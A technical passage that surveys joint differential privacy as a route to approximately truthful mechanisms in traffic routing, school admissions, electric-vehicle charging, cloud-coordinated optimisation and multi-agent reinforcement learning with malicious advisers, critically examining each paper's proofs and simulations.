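If the roads are built in proportion to the population, σ is about 1/n and k is 8Lm/α² regardless of the number of drivers. The noise then hardly grows with the city, while the number of cars on each road grows in proportion to the population, so the noise distorts the traffic counts less in a larger city.

### From public counts to private routes

The noisy counts satisfy ordinary differential privacy, but the routes can't. Rogers and Roth connect the counts to the routes with an argument that Kearns and colleagues call the Billboard Lemma.

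If the service displayed the full history of noisy counts on a public billboard, each driver could replay their turns in the simulation using only the billboard and their own start and destination. At each turn, they would look up the counts at that moment, check whether another route seemed to save at least α, and switch if it did. Their final route would be the one the service would have suggested.

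Suppose one driver, Ana, changes her report. Her own route may change completely. Everyone else works out their route from the billboard and their own trip, so Ana's report can affect their routes only through the billboard. The billboard is differentially private, and further computation that doesn't use Ana's report can't weaken that protection. So the joint list of everyone else's routes is differentially private with respect to Ana's report, as joint differential privacy requires.

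Under the stopping rule, the service gives up if a driver has switched too often, and that failure may itself reveal something about the driver. Rogers and Roth show that this happens with probability at most β, and they account for it with the small constant δ in the looser form of the definition.

### What a driver can still gain

Suppose a mediator is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private. Suppose also that, with probability at least 1 − β, its suggestions form an equilibrium up to an error of η, so that no driver could save more than η by taking another route. Kearns and colleagues prove that if everyone else reports truthfully and follows the advice, a driver who does anything else gains at most

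η + U(ε + β + δ),

where U is the largest possible utility, or here the cost of the worst possible trip. An honest driver's route is within η of the best response to the others' routes, and a lie can make the best response worth at most about U(ε + δ) more. The remaining term, Uβ, covers the cases in which the mediator fails to find an equilibrium.

The result holds for every possible list of destinations, so drivers don't need to know anything about each other's plans. It also covers drivers who don't use the service at all.

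A smaller ε reduces the second part of the limit but makes the counts noisier, which increases η. With the best balance and σ of order 1/n, Rogers and Roth's limit on the gain is a constant times

L · (m · (log n)^(5/2) / n)^(1/4).

Ignoring the logarithm, the limit is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of drivers, so a city needs sixteen times as many drivers to halve it. The table shows the limit for a network of 100 roads, assuming the unknown constant is 1 and the worst possible trip takes two hours.

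| Drivers | Limit as a share of the worst trip | Limit in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a town) | 127% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 (a large city) | 52% | 62 |
| 100,000,000 | 20% | 23 |

In the town, the limit is longer than the whole trip, so it guarantees nothing. In the large city, it still allows a driver to save an hour.

The true constant is much larger than 1. If routes have up to ten roads and α is a tenth of the worst trip, the formula gives k = 8,000 switches per driver, and the service must add enough noise to hide all of them. With the proof's constants included, a network of 100 roads needs billions of drivers before the limit falls below the cost of the worst trip. In practice, the simulated drivers would probably switch far less often. A service could set a lower k and add less noise, but the proof would no longer show that early stopping is rare.

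### Ordinary roads without noise

Rogers and Roth's proof allows costs to fall as well as rise with crowding. On ordinary roads, where an extra car never speeds up the others, drivers already have little to gain by lying to a service that computes an exact equilibrium without noise.

This follows from comparing the equilibrium for the honest reports with the equilibrium after one driver lies, again with σ = 1/n. In each equilibrium, none of the other drivers could save more than L/n by switching to their route in the other equilibrium. Adding up these conditions over all the drivers shows that the squared changes in delay, summed over all roads, are at most 4L/n. The total delay on any route therefore differs by at most 2L/√n between the two equilibria, and the liar gains at most 2L/√n + L/n.

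This is about 2% of the worst trip for 10,000 drivers and 0.2% for a million. If the worst trip takes two hours, that is about 2.4 minutes in the town and 14 seconds in the city. Rogers and Roth note that exact equilibria can be hard to compute, but using a close approximation raises these figures only slightly.

A service that only needs drivers to report their destinations honestly for ordinary car trips therefore has a better guarantee without noise. Noise is more useful when crowding can lower costs, as with the minibuses, or when drivers want to keep their destinations private.

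### Small effects, saboteurs and false accounts

Rogers and Roth's guarantee requires many drivers who each have little effect on the others. Its limit is proportional to L · (m · n · σ²)^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so it shrinks only if σ falls faster than 1/√n. If the number of drivers in a city quadruples and the roads stay the same, each extra car causes as much delay as before, and the limit rises by about 40%.

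The theorem on truthful reporting also does not establish what a driver should do if many others lie or ignore the service. A limit on the gain from lying won't deter a malicious driver, but joint differential privacy limits the harm that driver can do to others. One false destination raises the expected cost of any other driver's trip by at most about Lε, plus the small direct effect of the malicious driver's own car.

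However, the best choice of ε shrinks only as n^(-1/4), while the number of possible victims grows with n, so the limit on total harm grows roughly like n^(3/4). Each driver has better protection in a larger city, but a saboteur who wants to waste the most total time may have more to gain there.

One person may also control many reports. According to MyNorthwest, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a wagon with 99 phones through Berlin, and their reports of slow movement fooled Google Maps within minutes. A saboteur could similarly register 99 accounts with false destinations. The privacy parameter for a group of 99 is 99ε, so even at ε = 0.01 the guarantee would be very weak.

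### Mediators that can check reports

Kearns and colleagues distinguish weak mediators, which can't verify what users report, from strong ones, which can. In both cases, users may choose not to use the mediator or may ignore its advice. A navigation service is usually a weak mediator because it can't check where someone intends to go. A mediator for organ donation could be strong if it can test patients' blood types.

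A strong mediator works in every large game, meaning one in which no player's action much affects anyone else's payoff. Kearns and colleagues' weak mediator covers only large congestion games. They cite later work by Cummings and co-authors on weak mediators for aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions.

Rogers and Roth's mediator computes a Nash equilibrium, the kind used so far, while the strong mediator computes a correlated equilibrium, in which suggestions may depend on shared randomness. For example, a driver who sees a green traffic light knows that the cross traffic sees red, and both do best by obeying.

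Correlated advice can reward lying if the mediator can't check reports. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which two people each choose the beach or the mountains. The first doesn't care about the outcome, so the mediator flips a coin for them. The second gets a payoff of 0.5 for going to the beach. A sociable second person gets an additional payoff of 1 for ending up with the first, while an unsociable one gets an additional 1 for avoiding them.

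The mediator always sends a sociable second person to the beach, for an average payoff of 1. It sends an unsociable one wherever the first person isn't going, so the advice reveals where the first person will be. A sociable person can therefore claim to be unsociable, do the opposite of what the mediator suggests, and always meet the first person, which raises their average payoff to 1.25. Joint differential privacy still holds with ε = 0, because the second person's report has no effect on the first person's advice.

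To find a correlated equilibrium, the strong mediator simulates players who gradually favour actions that have worked well, and adds noise to the payoffs they learn from. If each player has A possible actions and affects others' payoffs by about 1/n, the limit on the gain is roughly √(A · log n)/n^(1/4), on a scale where the highest payoff is 1. With two actions and a million players, and ignoring constants, that is about 0.17. This method is poor for routing because A can be very large. A driver travelling between opposite corners of a ten-by-ten-block grid has 184,756 shortest routes to choose from.

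Kearns and colleagues prove that in some large games with two actions per player, any jointly private method with a fixed ε has an equilibrium error of at least about 1/√(n log n). For a million players, this lower bound is around 0.0003, far below their mediator's guaranteed maximum error, so better methods may exist.

### Tolls and total travel time

An equilibrium found by a mediator can still be inefficient, because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. Rogers and Roth note that even when delays rise linearly with traffic, total travel time can be up to 2.5 times the minimum.

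Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators*, add tolls to bring total travel time close to the minimum. The right toll for a road is the delay that one more car causes everyone else on it, and that delay depends on where people want to go. A driver could therefore gain by reporting a false destination, either by lowering the tolls on their route or by steering others away from it.

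The mediator first computes nearly optimal traffic under joint differential privacy. It then adds noise to the number of cars on each road and sets fixed tolls from the noisy counts. The tolls are the same for everyone and satisfy ordinary differential privacy. Some drivers could still save a lot by switching, and the mediator moves them to better routes. Rogers and colleagues prove that there are few of these drivers, so moving them hardly affects the rest.

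With n drivers and m roads, delay is measured on a scale where one road's delay can be as high as n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average trip is then within about m · n^(4/5) of the optimum, and a driver who lies gains at most about m^(3/2) · n^(4/5). For a million drivers, n^(4/5) is about 6% of n. The first bound is m times that, so with 100 roads it guarantees nothing for a million drivers.

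Without tolls, total travel time in an approximate equilibrium can differ from that in an exact one. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) studies traffic with so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on congestion. It finds that if delays are linear and every driver's route is within 1% of the fastest, total travel time can be about 10% higher or lower than in an exact equilibrium.

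In one of their examples, a trip has ten stretches, each with a road that slows as traffic increases and an alternative that always takes the same time. In the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the road that slows with traffic on every stretch. If a mediator has each driver use the alternative once, and spreads these detours evenly over the stretches, everyone's trip takes 9% less time. Each route is still only about 1% slower than the fastest available. A mediator could use drivers' tolerance for slightly slower routes to reduce congestion, but Rogers and Roth's algorithm accepts any approximate equilibrium, including a worse one.

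### Noisy counts in school admissions

*Approximately Stable, School Optimal, and Student-Truthful Many-to-One Matchings (via Differential Privacy)* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2014) uses noisy counts to assign students to schools. Each school starts with a high admission threshold and lowers it while its noisy enrolment count shows free places. Each student takes their favourite school among those whose thresholds they meet. The thresholds serve as the billboard and satisfy ordinary differential privacy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a student can therefore gain at most ε + δ by misreporting their preferences, even if other students lie. Without noise, the matching that schools like best can give students a reason to lie. However, the noise may leave some places empty. If the counts can be wrong by up to E students, each school holds back E places to avoid admitting too many, and up to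 2E may go unused even at a popular school. E grows with the square root of the number of schools. With 25 schools and ε = 0.1, E is 6,400 places even without the logarithmic factors, so the guarantee is useful only for schools far larger than any real one. If each student lists only a few schools, E depends on the length of the list instead of the number of schools.

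## Charging electric vehicles and sharing limited resources

Electricity is easier to share out than school places, because a car's charging rate can vary from hour to hour. If all owners charge in the evening, they add to the load when households use the most power. A scheduler can move charging into the night, but it relies on owners to report their needs. In *An approximately truthful mechanism for electric vehicle charging via joint differential privacy*, Han, Topcu and Pappas (2015) give this job to a mediator, which aims to meet every owner's reported needs with as little effect on the grid as possible.

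### A lie that moves a neighbour's charging

*Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) describes a car owner who prefers to charge after midnight and misreports the household's other electricity use. Suppose two households share a supply. Each uses 10 kWh before midnight and 5 kWh after, and has a car that needs another 10 kWh. In each period, the price in cents per kWh equals the households' combined use in kWh. If both report honestly, the scheduler evens out the load at 25 kWh per period by giving each car 2.5 kWh before midnight and 7.5 kWh after, and each household pays $6.25.

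Now the first household claims to use nothing before midnight and 15 kWh after it. In response, the scheduler moves two-thirds of each car's remaining night charging to the evening, so each car should take 7.5 kWh before midnight and 2.5 kWh after. The second household follows this schedule, but the first charges only after midnight, when power is now cheaper. The first household pays 12.5 cents less than before, and the second pays 25 cents more.

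### Noise on a signal that every car receives

Han and colleagues use joint differential privacy to limit this kind of influence and show that the resulting schedule is approximately truthful. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the guarantee weakens as the computation takes more steps.

A related paper, Han, Topcu and Pappas (2014), *Differentially Private Distributed Constrained Optimization*, explains in detail how to add noise to a charging schedule, although it proves only privacy and not truthfulness. Each car i has a maximum charging rate in every time slot and a total amount of energy that it needs. Its schedule rᵢ lists its charging rate in each slot. The scheduler tries to minimise

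U = ½ · ‖d + Σᵢ rᵢ/m‖²,

where m is the number of households and d is their average load from everything except cars. This makes the total load as even as the cars' needs allow. The computation repeats these steps K times:

1. A server adds up the cars' tentative schedules and computes a signal proportional to the total load in each slot.
2. The server adds random noise to the signal and broadcasts it.
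3. Each car reduces its charging in slots where the signal is high, and then picks the nearest schedule that meets its own needs.

The final schedule is a weighted average of the tentative ones. The noise w comes from a version of the Laplace distribution for lists of numbers, with density proportional to

exp(−2ε‖w‖ / (K(K − 1)LΔ)).

Δ is the most that a changed report can shift one car's schedule in a single step, and L converts that shift into a change in the signal. Han and colleagues prove that Δ is at most 2δr + δE, where δr and δE are the largest changes in a car's charging limits and energy needs that the guarantee covers. A false report affects every step and its effects build up, so the noise grows roughly with the square of K. Going from 6 steps to 12 multiplies the noise by 4.4. But if the server chooses too few steps, the schedule will still be far from the best one.

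Han and colleagues simulate 100,000 cars among 500,000 households over 52 slots of 15 minutes. With ε = 0.1 and six steps, the noise in each slot has a standard deviation equivalent to about 84 watts per household. That is large compared with the average of 130 watts per household needed to charge all the cars. The schedule still resembles the best one but fluctuates somewhat more.

The proven upper limit on the loss in schedule quality is proportional to 1/(nε)^(1/4), where n is the number of cars, so halving the limit takes sixteen times as many cars. Doubling ε lowers the limit by 16%, but in simulations it reduced the loss by about 38%.

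### What an owner can still gain

Each car works out its schedule from the public signal and its own needs, so by the billboard argument used for drivers, the other cars' schedules are jointly differentially private with respect to any one owner's report. Rogers and colleagues explain that this leads to approximate truthfulness if the mediator also computes an equilibrium. Whether the charging schedule is an equilibrium depends on what the owners want.

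If the price in each slot is proportional to the load, the schedule that best evens out the load is also the cheapest one for every car at those prices. An owner who cares only about the bill can therefore gain from lying only if the lie changes the prices. But some owners may want a full battery by 2 a.m. in case they have to go out. They can claim they leave at 2 a.m. every night, and the scheduler will charge their cars by then. Joint differential privacy doesn't prevent this lie, because it works entirely through the liar's own schedule.

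Owners who care only about the bill have little reason to lie even without noise. When one owner lies, the load per household under the best schedule changes by at most the change in the liar's own schedule divided by the number of households, or about 0.03 watts in the simulated town. The two neighbours in the earlier example could move prices because there were only two. Among 100,000 cars, 84 watts of noise protects the owners' privacy but adds almost no deterrent to lying about their needs.

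### A cloud computer with prices for shared limits

Hale and Egerstedt (2015), in *Approximately Truthful Multi-Agent Optimization Using Cloud-Enforced Joint Differential Privacy*, consider agents with more general shared constraints. Agent i chooses a state xᵢ, such as a position or a level of power use, from a private set of options and wants to minimise a private cost fᵢ(xᵢ). The agents must jointly satisfy g(x) ≤ 0, which might require a group of robots to stay close together.

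A cloud computer coordinates them. It keeps a list μ with one number for each constraint, which works like a price for breaking it. At each step k, the agents and the cloud apply these rules:

xᵢ(k+1) = Π[xᵢ(k) − γₖ(∇fᵢ(xᵢ(k)) + qᵢ(k) + αₖxᵢ(k))]

μ(k+1) = Π[μ(k) + γₖ(g(x(k)) + w_g(k) − αₖμ(k))]

qᵢ(k) = (∂g/∂xᵢ(x(k)) + wᵢ(k))ᵀ μ(k)

The first rule moves the agent towards a lower cost, adjusted by the signal qᵢ from the cloud. The second raises the price of any constraint the agents are breaking. The third computes the signal, which reflects how the agent's state affects the constraints at current prices. Π moves a result to the nearest allowed value. The step size γₖ and the small stabilising factor αₖ both shrink over time.

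After each step, every agent reports its state to the cloud. An agent can report a false state so that the constraints restrict it less and the other agents more. The cloud can't detect this because it has no information about the agent's costs or options.

Hale and Egerstedt add the noise terms wᵢ and w_g to dilute the effect of such lies. They draw these from Laplace distributions with scales LᵢB/ε and K_gB/ε, where Lᵢ and K_g measure how much ∂g/∂xᵢ and g change when the reported states change. B is the largest total lie, summed over all steps, that the guarantee covers. Because B limits the total, the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of steps, whereas it does for car charging. They justify this limit by assuming that agents are opportunistic but not malicious, which excludes saboteurs, who would have no reason to keep their lies within B.

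### A guarantee that holds without noise

The main theorem applies when ε is below 1. It states that an honest agent's expected cost is at most β higher than its cost if it lied, where

β = 2 · maxᵢ ρᵢ + ελᵢ.

Here λᵢ is an upper limit on agent i's cost. By Lemma 8 of the same paper, agent i's costs in any two of its possible states differ by at most ρᵢ.

This lemma is enough to prove the theorem. No lie can save an agent more than the difference between its highest and lowest possible costs, which is at most ρᵢ, and β is more than twice that. The guarantee would hold if the cloud added no noise, or even if it let the liar choose the outcome. Hale and Egerstedt suggest that an operator can counteract false information by reducing ε, but this shrinks only the part of β that the guarantee doesn't need. (Their proof also arrives at 2ελᵢ where the theorem has ελᵢ. The slip does no harm, since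 the bound holds without that term.)

The proof lacks the equilibrium condition that keeps an honest agent close to its best option under the traffic mediators. Here the shared constraints may place an honest agent far from the option it prefers, so the proof allows twice for the largest possible difference in cost.

The privacy proof also has a gap. It shows that each noisy quantity is individually ε-private, but one agent's reports affect several of them, so their privacy parameters add up. For the liar in the simulation below, the total is about 1.5ε.

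### Eight agents and one liar

Hale and Egerstedt test the method with eight agents in a square from −10 to 10 on each axis. Each agent's cost is half the squared distance to its target point. Four constraints keep overlapping groups of three agents close together. With ε = ln 3 and B = 3, the noise scales range from 5.46 to 16.38 for the agents' signals, and the noise scale for the constraints is 327.69. The step size is 0.01/k^(3/5).

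The method runs for 250,000 steps with every agent honest, and for another 250,000 with agent 6 always reporting its target, (10, 10), instead of its real position. In the honest run, the agents' combined positions end up only 0.54 from the exact solution, and the prices 0.69. This is good evidence that the method can find the right answer despite heavy noise, because its shrinking step sizes average the noise out. In the second run, misreporting lowers agent 6's cost by less than a tenth of β throughout.

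The chosen ε, ln 3 (about 1.10), is above the theorem's limit of 1, but the result still holds because the proof requires only that e^ε ≤ 1 + 2ε. At ε = ln 3, the left side is 3 and the right side is about 3.2.

The size of the lie is a more serious problem. Without noise, the solution puts an honest agent 6 near (3, −2). A report of (10, 10) is wrong by 7 units in one direction and 12 in the other, or 19 in total. That error alone is about six times the limit B = 3 for the whole run, and the errors from 250,000 such reports add up to nearly five million. Even for one such report, the noise guarantees only that the probability of any given signal changes by a factor of at most 3^(19/3), or about 1,000.

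Keeping the gain from lying below a tenth of β is also an easy test to pass. The paper's definitions give ρ = 800 for agent 6 and a β of around 2,500, so a tenth of β is about 250. Agent 6's cost can't exceed 400 anywhere in the square. At the honest solution it is only about 95, so a lie that eliminated it entirely would gain less than 4% of β.

Hale and Egerstedt don't simulate the same lie without noise, so we can't tell from their simulation whether noise reduces the gain from lying. Their convergence theorem suggests that noise makes little difference to that gain in the long run. If agent 6 always reports (10, 10), the other seven agents solve an ordinary problem with one position fixed, and the shrinking steps average out the noise in that problem too. Zero-mean noise also failed to deter the shopkeeper whose subsidy was proportional to the published mean.

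Agent 6 could achieve zero cost without a false report by staying at (10, 10), reporting that position truthfully and ignoring the cloud's signals. The other agents would gather around it until all the constraints held. Hale and Egerstedt exclude this by assuming that even a liar follows its signals. Under that assumption, the simulated lie should eventually raise the agent's cost, because the signal keeps pushing agent 6 towards the others as long as its reported position doesn't change. Without noise, the update rules drive the agent's real position to (−10, −10), where its cost is 400.

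### Charging without a central computer

Chen and colleagues later removed the central computer. In their method, each car exchanges noisy messages with a few others and uses them to estimate the average load. The step sizes shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, which keeps the total ε finite however long the computation runs.

The new guarantee has the same weakness as the old one. It limits an owner's gain from lying to

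η = (L₁ + L₂L_g)D + 2εD_f.

Here L₁ measures how quickly the owner's cost changes with the car's own schedule, L₂ measures how quickly it changes with the average load, and L_g measures how quickly the average load changes with the schedules. D is the largest distance between two possible schedules, and D_f is the owner's highest possible cost. The first term covers the difference in cost between any two outcomes, so this limit also holds without noise. Chen and colleagues call the first term "intrinsic" and attribute only the second to false information, but reducing ε cannot bring η below the first term.

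Quickly shrinking steps also make the schedule worse, because the computation may stall before it reaches the best schedule. Chen and colleagues prove that the error is at most on the order of a constant plus 1/η². In their test of these settings, the first step accounts for about 85% of the total step size, so later information has little effect on the schedule.

Their simulations include the comparison missing from the earlier paper. They use 100,000 cars of ten models and real data on electricity demand. In each of three runs, the 10,000 owners of one model give false figures for their household demand. The liars save less than they do under an older algorithm without noise, and the total cost rises less. But the two algorithms also differ in their step sizes and in how they combine messages, so the improvement may not come from the noise. The privacy guarantee weakens with each extra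 liar, so it offers little help against 10,000 of them.

Payments are an alternative to noise. *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (2025) proposes payments from drivers to a charging station that make honesty each driver's best choice, whatever the others report. Unlike joint differential privacy, this can also deter lies that affect only the liar's own schedule. Chen and colleagues object that such payments need a central collector and often don't balance, but they concede that owners may have less reason to join a scheme that offers no money. Researchers on a US project that runs until August 2027 aim to make the privacy methods exactly truthful instead of approximately truthful. According to CPS-VO's *Ensure Privacy and Truthfulness in Self-interested Multi-agent Cyber-physical Systems*, they also plan to test coordinated charging on real cars with Ford.

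### Noise that helps one agent and hurts another

So far, the harm from noise has been a worse overall result. Chiu and Hale (2026), in *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study how noise affects each agent when the agents' aims conflict, though they don't study lying. In their games, agents steer states that respond linearly to their actions, and each agent's cost function depends on squared distances from targets and on squared effort. The agents add noise to the states and targets they send to a cloud computer, which calculates equilibrium strategies for them.

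If only the targets are noisy, agent i's long-run average cost changes by

tr((Qⁱ + FᵀRⁱF)Σ).

Σ describes the size of the noise, Qⁱ contains the agent's weights on distances from the targets, Rⁱ contains its weights on effort, and F measures how strongly the noise affects everyone's actions. If an agent dislikes both distance and effort, noise can't lower its cost. But noise can lower the cost of an agent with a negative weight in Qⁱ, because that agent benefits from distance.

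Chiu and Hale demonstrate both cases with two agents, averaging over 2,000 simulated runs. In the first game, each agent wants to be far from its own target and slightly prefers the other to be close to its target. Adding noise to agent 1's target lowers agent 1's cost from −4.47 to −6.45 and, according to the formula, raises agent 2's cost by at least 0.2. In the second game, each agent wants to be close to its own target, and the same noise raises agent 1's cost from 6.03 to 8.04.

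Agent 1 gains almost entirely because the game's cost depends on the distance to the noisy target, not the true one. Noise with variance 1 in each of two coordinates adds 2 to the expected squared distance, and agent 1's weight of −1 turns this into a gain of 2. The agents' behaviour hardly matters in this example, because one unit of control moves a state by only 0.01. If the cost were measured against the true target, agent 1 would be about as well off as before.

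## Learning agents that receive false advice

In the charging and control schemes, every agent knows its own costs from the start. In reinforcement learning, an agent must learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Agents can learn faster by asking each other for advice, but a malicious agent can give advice that impairs the others' learning. Researchers have tried to limit this damage by adding noise to the records that agents use to choose their advisers. But if those records are accurate, the noise makes agents follow bad advisers more often.

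### How agents learn from each other

In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a table of numbers. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, which the field calls a state. After each action, the agent updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the entry, and γ sets how much future rewards count.

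In *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020) simulate robots that search a grid for disaster victims. A robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a victim, −5 for hitting an obstacle and 0 for an ordinary step. Suppose the learning rate α stays at 0.2 and every entry in a robot's table starts at zero. Hitting an obstacle lowers the entry for that move to −1, and hitting it again lowers the entry to −1.8. Advice from a neighbour that already knows about the obstacle could spare the robot both collisions.

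Shen (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Reinforcement Learning*, traces advice between learning agents to human experts who coached a single program. Later, trained programs did the teaching. In more recent systems, all the agents learn at once, and each can teach in states it knows well and ask for help in others. Shen gives the example of a university course whose students run an assignment on one of several servers. Students who have run it often can tell the others which server works best.

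A student who wants to keep the best server free might misreport by recommending a slow one, but gains nothing from this once the servers are no longer crowded. A malicious teacher recommends bad actions to hinder the other agents. According to Ye and colleagues, other advising methods covered only benign and cooperative agents.

### A noisy choice of teacher

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning*, consider teachers that always give false advice. Their method works as follows:

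1. A student asks its neighbours for advice.
2. For each neighbour, the student looks up the rewards that followed that neighbour's earlier advice.
3. The student adds Laplace noise to these rewards.
4. The student turns the noisy rewards into probabilities, with better chances for teachers whose noisy rewards are higher, and draws the teacher whose advice it will follow.
5. The student acts on the advice and adds the resulting reward to that teacher's record.
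6. Each exchange uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. When the budget runs out, the agents stop communicating and learn alone.

Zhu and colleagues describe the selection in step 4 as an exponential mechanism in the text of their survey, but their summary table lists the Laplace mechanism. The table is right because the original method adds Laplace noise to the rewards. All four of its authors also co-wrote the survey.

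The same group's work on rescue robots describes one way to turn noisy values into probabilities. The robots use it to choose actions, but a student could equally use it to choose teachers. The student would average the noisy rewards, weighted by the current probabilities. It would then raise or lower each teacher's probability by a small factor ζ times the difference between that teacher's reward and the average, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

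Suppose a student has an honest teacher whose advice earns 0.8 and a malicious one whose advice earns 0.2, and starts with equal probabilities for the two. With ζ = 0.1 and no noise, one update moves the probabilities to 0.53 and 0.47, and further updates keep moving them in the same direction. Adding noise keeps the average shift at 0.03 until a probability gets close to 0 or 1, but makes each shift erratic. If a teacher's reward can vary by 1, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.1 at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it is 1, which is as wide as the whole range of probabilities.

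The cap on messages follows from the composition rule, under which the privacy parameters of successive choices add up. With a total budget of 10, a student can make 100 choices at ε = 0.1 or 10 at ε = 1. A student who chooses more accurately can therefore make fewer choices, although accuracy has no natural connection to the resources a message uses. A simple counter would limit messages just as well.

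Ye and colleagues use such a counter for the rescue robots. Each robot has a communication budget C that is independent of ε, and it asks for advice with probability √(C′/C)/√n, where C′ is the remaining budget and n is the number of times it has visited the current state. With half the budget left, a robot asks 35% of the time in a state it has visited four times and 14% of the time after 25 visits. It doesn't ask until n reaches a set minimum, which keeps it from using up its budget early. Shen also uses budgets, giving each agent one for asking and one for teaching.

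### What noise adds to a record of past rewards

Past rewards already count against a bad teacher, so the noise needs its own justification. Take the same two teachers, with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose the student adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to each average and follows the teacher with the higher result. Without noise, the student never follows the malicious teacher again. With noise, it does so with probability

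½ · e^(−0.6ε) · (1 + 0.3ε).

The student might instead have to rely on what teachers report about themselves. Zhu and colleagues describe the reward history as "provided by neighbors". A malicious teacher could then claim an average of 1 and look better than the honest one. The table shows how often the student follows the malicious teacher in each case.

| ε | Accurate record (0.2 against 0.8) | False record (1 against 0.8) |
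|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 55% |
| 5 | 6% | 72% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 86% |
| No noise | 0% | 100% |

Adding noise to an accurate record can only make the student more likely to follow the malicious teacher. The exponential mechanism has the same drawback, and at ε = 1 the student would follow the malicious teacher 43% of the time. Noise does help when the record is false, but the student would still follow the malicious teacher at least 50% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the records and tossing a coin. A student that keeps its own records avoids the problem.

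Noise can also help when a student has little experience. Suppose the honest teacher's first piece of advice happens to earn 0.1, while the malicious teacher's earns 0.2. A student that always follows the higher average might never return to the honest teacher. At ε = 1, the noisy choice still picks the honest teacher 48% of the time, which gives the student a chance to correct its mistake. But reinforcement learners can get this benefit without differential privacy. They commonly try a random option now and then, and they can do this less often as their records improve.

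The table assumes that ε limits the influence of a teacher's entire record. A designer could instead let ε cover a single piece of advice. Changing one reward in an average of k rewards moves the average by at most 1/k, so the noise scale drops to 1/(kε). At ε = 0.1, the chance of following the malicious teacher then falls from 49% after one piece of advice from each teacher to 24% after 20 and 0.5% after 100. By then, however, the student has made 200 choices with a combined privacy parameter of 20, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 485 million. The student avoids the malicious teacher because it has learned a lot from the rewards, and differential privacy is meant to limit that kind of learning.

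### What the experiments compare

Zhu and colleagues report that, with malicious agents present, the private method earns more total reward, learns faster and sends fewer messages than a benchmark in which agents broadcast their requests to all neighbours. This suggests that the method as a whole is useful, but it differs from broadcasting in how it selects teachers, in its noise and in its limit on messages, and the comparison does not establish which of these is responsible. To isolate the effect of the noise, researchers would have to run the same student with the same records and message limit but without noise. The calculation above suggests that a student with accurate records would do better in that test, as long as it still tried other teachers occasionally.

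The experiments with rescue robots have a similar problem, because their method, differential advising, isn't a defence against malicious agents. It lets a robot use advice from a slightly different state, such as one with an extra obstacle nearby, after adding noise to the adviser's Q-values. The simulations use two to six robots on grids from 12 by 8 to 24 by 16 cells, with ε = 1, and average the results over 500 runs. On the larger grids with fixed targets, the robots take up to 20% fewer steps and hit up to 25% fewer obstacles than robots without advice. Compared with robots using an older advising method, they take up to 10% fewer steps and hit up to 15% fewer obstacles.

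The older method uses advice only from identical states and passes on recommended actions instead of Q-values. Differential advising can therefore use more advice, and the advice is more detailed. Either difference could explain the improvement, even if the noise had no effect.

Ye and colleagues also present a theorem that noisy advice raises an agent's average reward with probability at least 1 − β, for any β between 0 and 1. But their formula for the size of the gain is positive only if β is above ½. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain only with a probability below one half, and symmetric noise is positive half the time anyway. The proof also counts the noise itself as part of the reward, so a robot's "reward" can rise because its estimates are too high, even if it hasn't found any more victims.

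The stated ε of 1 is also too low. The rewards for a victim and an obstacle differ by 15 and the learning rate is 0.2, so two Q-values can differ by 3 after one update, and the robots add noise with scale 3 for this reason. As the robots keep learning, the difference can approach 15, and noise with scale 3 then gives an ε of 5.

### Avoiding a bad teacher without identifying it

In their summary table, Zhu and colleagues say one disadvantage of the avoidance method is that it can't identify malicious agents. A student follows their advice less often, but they stay in the system and other students continue to ask them for advice.

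Differential privacy also limits how well a student can avoid teachers who give bad advice. Suppose a student chooses among ten teachers by a rule that treats them all alike. If they have identical records, each has a 10% chance of selection. If the privacy guarantee covers a teacher's whole record, changing one teacher's record to the worst possible one cannot lower that teacher's chance below 10% · e^(−ε), which is 9% at ε = 0.1 and 3.7% at ε = 1. Compared with choosing at random, the student can therefore avoid at most a share 1 − e^(−ε) of the bad advice, or less than a tenth at ε = 0.1. A small value of 1 − e^(−ε) was useful in the auctions because a bidder gained little by lying, but here it means that a saboteur loses little influence by giving bad advice.

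*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) studies agents that must find the most rewarding of several options and can recommend options to each other. Honest agents recommend the option they currently believe is best, while malicious agents may recommend anything. With earlier algorithms, a single malicious agent is enough to remove the proven benefit of collaboration. The paper proposes that honest agents learn who gives bad recommendations and communicate less with them. Collaboration then helps again, whatever strategy the malicious agents use, provided they are few compared with the number of options.

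Students can also compare several teachers' answers. Shen mentions a method by Zhan and co-authors that combines advice by majority vote. Suppose a student has two possible actions and five teachers. Four teachers are honest, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The fifth is malicious and always wrong. Following a random teacher gives the right action 64% of the time, while following the majority gives it 82% of the time. The vote works from the first question, before the student has any records, but it needs five answers to each question.

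False advice can cause harm that does not show up in records of immediate rewards. In the rescue simulation, an ordinary step earns nothing, whether it brings a robot closer to a victim or takes it further away. An adviser that sends robots in the wrong direction without making them hit anything looks no worse than an honest one until the robots take later rewards into account. The robots also rely on each adviser to judge its own competence and stay silent if it has visited a state less often than the student, but a malicious adviser has no reason to obey that rule.

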